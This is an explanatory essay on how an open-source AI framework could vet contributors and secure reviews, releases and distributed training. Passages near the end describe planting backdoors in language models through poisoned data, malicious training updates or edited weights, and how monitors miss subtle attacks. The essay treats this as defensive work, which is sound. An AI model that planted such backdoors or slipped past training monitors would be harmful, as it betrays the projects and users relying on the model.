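A committer can do far more damage than someone who sends a single patch, so a project gains more by checking its committers carefully than by checking everyone lightly. Suppose an American foundation hosts an open-source AI framework, and the framework's team also trains a model and publishes its weights. People in dozens of countries contribute, and a few work for sanctioned companies. The project could base its policy on what each person can change.

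### Checks that rise with power

In this example, a reviewer is someone who can approve and merge code.

| Level of power | Legal check | Identity evidence | Technical limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off patch author | None, unless the patch points to a sanctioned company or place | An account and a sign-off line | Cannot merge; tests run without access to passwords or keys | Reviewers, with the foundation's lawyers if sanctions may apply |
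| Regular contributor | Employer against the sanctions list | A record of work and the name of the current employer | May open more pull requests, but still cannot merge | Two reviewers |
| Reviewer | Employer, its owners and the person's location | Confirmation from the employer, or another document if there is none | Cannot approve their own changes or switch off protections | Existing reviewers vote; the foundation does the legal check |
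| Release publisher | The same, repeated every year | An identity document, which the foundation checks in private | Needs a second person's approval and cannot upload files by hand | Lead maintainers and the foundation |
| Custodian of training data or weights | The same, plus export controls on anything unpublished | The same, plus an employment contract or written agreement | Needs a second person's approval to replace a file; the system logs all access | The organisation that trains the model |

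The consequences of a sanctions list match depend on the contributor's role. The project may be able to merge a finished patch from a sanctioned company's engineer, but it couldn't safely make that engineer a reviewer. Volunteers can't be expected to trace a company's owners, so the foundation should do it. The Linux Foundation already gives its projects a legal contact, and it warns communities not to overreact to sanctions.

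The team has reason to ask about citizenship only if its unpublished weights fall under American export controls, because it may then need a licence before showing them to some foreign colleagues. Lawyers should establish whether the weights are controlled before the team asks anyone.

Identity checks are useful mainly for confirming that two reviewers are different people. They can't show that someone is trustworthy, and a careful impostor may pass them. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a widely used set of standards for securing software supply chains, describes an attacker who submits a change from one account and approves it from another. Under the standard, projects should prevent anyone from controlling two accounts with review rights, including through a bot. The XZ attacker apparently ran several false accounts, so the risk is realistic.

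People should decide which contributors to promote, because an attacker can easily meet a numerical target. BoostSecurity's *From Pandora's Box to Nuclear Fishing* found that reviewdog, a code-checking tool that attackers compromised, had automatically made people maintainers after they fixed typos.

Training data doesn't fit the levels neatly, because someone who only adds text to a dataset has little formal power but could still plant a backdoor in a model. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough. The project could record who supplied each document and keep new material separate until a custodian accepts it. If a supplier later proved malicious, the team could find and remove that person's documents, though it would have to retrain any model already trained on them.

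### Stopping a bad change before it merges

Technical safeguards apply to everyone, so they also protect against someone who steals an honest maintainer's account. The first is a protected branch, a version of the code that people can change only through an agreed process. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels of protection, and the highest requires two trusted people to agree to every change. A trusted author counts as one of the two, so their patch needs one other trusted reviewer, while a stranger's patch needs two. vLLM requires approval from one committer, which meets this part of the standard for a committer's patch but not for a stranger's.

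An attacker could get a harmless patch approved and then replace the code, unless approval covers only the final version. They could also disguise a program as a documentation file if the project lets documentation through without full review. An administrator could switch off the protection that enforces review, add a change and switch it back on, so switching it off should require a second person and leave a record.

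Two-person review fails if both reviewers are in on the attack, or if a reviewer approves the code without reading it or misses a well-disguised flaw. SLSA does not currently address any of these threats, and it notes that adding more reviewers brings diminishing returns. The project could require the two approvals to come from people with different employers. That would stop a company, American or Chinese, from getting a backdoor approved by its own staff alone, but a government with agents in two companies could get around it.

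Requiring a second approval on every change would roughly double the reviewing that vLLM's committers do. Our example project might require one only for build scripts, release settings, code that loads models, and unreadable test files like the ones that hid the XZ backdoor. Attackers would then target everything else, so the project would have to revisit the list.

Signed commits only stop an attacker from putting a maintainer's name on a change, and they don't help if the attacker has stolen the maintainer's key.

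### Protecting the release

Many projects used to store a permanent password for publishing packages. With short-lived credentials, the build system receives a token that soon expires. A key like the one LiteLLM forgot to cancel would be useless months later, but an attacker can still steal a token before it expires.

The Mini Shai-Hulud attackers did this in May 2026 to TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that they opened a pull request from their own copy of the project, and a badly configured automated job ran their code with the main project's privileges. The code put poisoned files in a shared build store. When the project's release job used those files, the attackers' code read the publishing token from the machine's memory and uploaded 84 malicious packages.

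Every package came with valid build provenance, a signed record of where it came from and which system built it. The record was accurate, but it couldn't show that someone had tampered with the build. SLSA's build level 2, which these packages met, requires a hosted service to sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't tamper with another's files or access the signing key. SLSA concludes that level 3 would have prevented this attack. Level 3 would not stop a malicious change that two reviewers had approved, because the service would build the change as written.

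Both release jobs that published the malicious packages had failed. A much simpler alert, for packages published by failed jobs, could also have cut the exposure by hours.

With reproducible builds, the same source code always produces an identical package, so someone else can build it on a clean machine and compare the result with the published package. This catches tampering between the source and the release, and a similar comparison could have exposed the extra script in XZ's packaged release. It doesn't catch a backdoor in the source, which would appear in both packages.

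Model files need their own protection. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), safetensors, a file format that can't run hidden code, is now the default on the company's site. But a safetensors file can still contain malicious weights. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey of image models, describes attackers who edit a finished model's weights to add a backdoor without reducing its normal accuracy. The custodian could publish a signed fingerprint of the official weights, which would reveal later edits but not a backdoor added during training.

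### Do limits on pull requests address trust?

All these safeguards depend on reviewers having time to read. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by the time GitHub introduced its limits. Six experts argue in a policy paper, summarised by Zorz (2026) in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, that AI tools make submissions faster to write but people still have to judge them.

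Since June 2026, GitHub has let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, which mostly reduces volume. Pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them write access. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026) reports that maintainers can now also stop outsiders from opening issues, which are public bug reports and feature requests.

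The stricter setting, which accepts pull requests only from collaborators, could make security worse. Collaborators are people with write access, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), so a project that wanted patches from a regular contributor would have to give that person access they didn't otherwise need. The cap with exemptions suits the example project better. A patient attacker could comply with either setting, though, since a backdoor needs only one pull request.

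Vouching comes closer to addressing trust. Mitchell Hashimoto created Vouch in February 2026 for his terminal program, Ghostty. Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), a copy of its documentation, explains that trusted members add people to a plain-text list in the repository, and software can automatically close pull requests from anyone else. Members can also denounce someone and record a reason. Projects may import one another's lists, so someone vouched for in one project can contribute to another. Willison's *Vouch* (2026) notes that each project decides whom to vouch for and why.

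A vouch's reliability depends on the evidence behind it. Jia Tan's first patches to XZ were harmless and useful, so a maintainer would probably have vouched for them, and shared lists could have spread that mistake to other projects. Shared lists could also spread an unfair denunciation, and the person denounced might not know whom to ask for a correction. Maintainers tend to vouch for people they know, which may disadvantage a capable student in another country. The example project could use vouches to exempt regular contributors from the cap, but not to choose reviewers.

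Newcomers need a way to contribute that doesn't depend on reputation. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on honest first-time contributors. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated ten signs that a newcomer's AI-assisted patch was credible. The strongest signs were things the newcomer did during the review, such as keeping the change small, testing it and responding to comments. AI agents can imitate much of this behavior, so checking for it helps reviewers save time but doesn't reveal a saboteur.

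*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) recommends asking for more evidence when a change is riskier, whoever submits it. Under that approach, a corrected typo might need no explanation, while a change to the code that loads model files would need tests and a description of how it could fail.

### Checking work from unknown computers

If the example project let strangers lend computers to train its model, it could check their calculations instead of their identities. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) did this in *INTELLECT-2* for a model with 32 billion parameters, and used trusted machines to update the weights.

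Each unknown machine submitted its practice answers with a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A trusted machine repeated the calculations and compared the results with the fingerprint. Checking an answer this way was up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the trusted machine could process the finished answer all at once. Other checks confirmed that the unknown machine had attempted the assigned questions and hadn't cut its answers short. The scores it reported also had to fall within set limits, though this would not catch a false score that was plausible.

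Strangers helped train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, by training it on assigned text and submitting updates to its weights. Two earlier distributed training projects, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, had admitted only approved participants. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes software that measured whether each update improved the model's predictions on small samples of text. The software gave a negative score to any update that helped more with random text than with the participant's assigned text, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work. It also scaled down unusually large updates so that nobody could dominate the result.

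Open participation didn't ruin the finished model, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B. But a test of ordinary predictions could easily miss a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) found that one malicious participant could plant a hidden behaviour that still worked in 60 percent of cases after further safety training.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) placed trusted machines between groups of worker machines to look for unusual signals. The trusted machines caught the attacks that did the most damage to training more often than the subtle ones. The method assumes that most workers in each group are honest, and the researchers tested it on attempts to disrupt training, not on backdoors.

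Random audits may work better against hidden behaviour. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) greatly weakened backdoors by rechecking about 10 percent of training steps, without making the model less useful. Auditors have to tolerate small differences in results, because different chips don't produce exactly the same numbers even without tampering. Another auditing method, *OVIG* (2026), doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's state, the running figures that guide each update.

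Repeating a calculation also can't reveal poisoned data. If the agreed training text includes 250 malicious documents, a machine that follows the rules will train on them and pass every audit. The example project would be safest if it followed INTELLECT-2 and had strangers generate answers while trusted machines updated the weights. Custodians would check the data separately.

### Suspending and reinstating people

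Any of these checks can be wrong about someone. Some projects already have rules for removing maintainers. In vLLM's plug-in project for Huawei's Ascend chips, anyone can propose removing a maintainer for reasons such as long inactivity, and all current maintainers evaluate the proposal. PyTorch can move inactive maintainers to "emeritus" status, which recognises their past work.

The example project should publish its criteria before it needs them, including which lists it checks and which documents would clear someone. When it finds a possible match, it should tell the person why they were flagged and normally give them two weeks to respond. If waiting would break the law or leave a stolen account active, it could suspend their access at once and hear their side afterwards. In the meantime, another reviewer would look after their code.

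Documents should go to the foundation's lawyers through a private channel, never to the public repository or a maintainers' chat. The lawyers need to tell the project only whether the person may hold the role. They could delete the documents and keep a dated record of the result, unless the law requires them to keep more. A public notice could name the role and the rule. Naming the employer would let outsiders check the decision, as it did at QEMU, but the project should first consider whether doing so would put the person at risk.

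Someone who took no part in the decision should hear any appeal. An appeal can correct a mistaken identity, an outdated employer record or a wrong calculation of who owns a company, but it can't cancel a government's sanctions. Someone who lost their role because of their employer and later changes jobs should get it back once the lawyers confirm the move, without having to earn it again. If they have been away for years, they might first need to relearn the code.

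Once a year, the project should ask reviewers and publishers whether their employment has changed, and remove access that nobody uses. It should also publish how many people it flagged, how many it cleared and how long the decisions took. If it clears most of the people it flags, the check is probably too broad.

### Three policies compared

The project could choose a simpler policy that checks only official lists, or a stricter one that excludes citizens of certain countries.

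| | List-based checks only | Checks that rise with power | Nationality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Stops people who openly work for listed organisations | Limits what one person or stolen account can do | Removes some people a government could pressure, but misses liars and stolen accounts |
| Legality | Covers the main American duty, but not sanctions on territories | Can cover both, but requires care with personal data | Goes beyond sanctions law and risks discrimination claims |
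| Cost | Low | More work for reviewers and the foundation | Lost contributors, and citizenship checks on everyone |
| Fairness | Depends mainly on the employer, which some people can change | Asks everyone in the same role the same questions | Excludes people for something many cannot change |

List-based checks best suit a project with a few maintainers and little money. The foundation can do them quickly, which leaves the maintainers time to read code. The project would still need to watch for sanctions on places such as Iran, and it shouldn't treat a clean search result as evidence that someone is harmless.

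For a framework that millions of people install, it is better to make checks stricter as contributors gain more power over the project. This focuses most of the vetting on a few dozen people and leaves almost everyone else alone. The main risk is that the paperwork discourages volunteers from becoming reviewers, which would worsen the shortage of help that the XZ attacker exploited. The foundation should therefore pay for the checks and keep the questions short.

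A military user has the best case for a nationality rule. An attack on its systems could kill people, and it may have intelligence about foreign pressure that it can't share with volunteers. It can also investigate its own staff properly. But it doesn't need to control who contributes to the public project, because it can keep a separate copy, let only people with security clearance approve changes to that copy, and build the software on its own machines.

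Sylva, an open-source cloud platform for telecoms companies, already does something similar with outside components, but has no nationality rule. OpenSSF's *From Sigstore to CRA Readiness* (2026) explains that most of those components arrive unsigned. Sylva's team therefore scans them, patches them where necessary and signs a record of its own checks. It describes this as the most painful part of the work.

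A military copy of a fast-moving AI framework would take even more effort. Reviewing each of the 561 commits in vLLM's release 0.27.0 for ten minutes would take about 94 hours, more than one person's full-time work over the two weeks between releases. Ten minutes is also rarely enough to find a carefully hidden backdoor. The military could save time by removing features it doesn't use or by skipping releases. If it skipped releases, it would need to add urgent security fixes separately, or attackers could exploit flaws the public project had already fixed.
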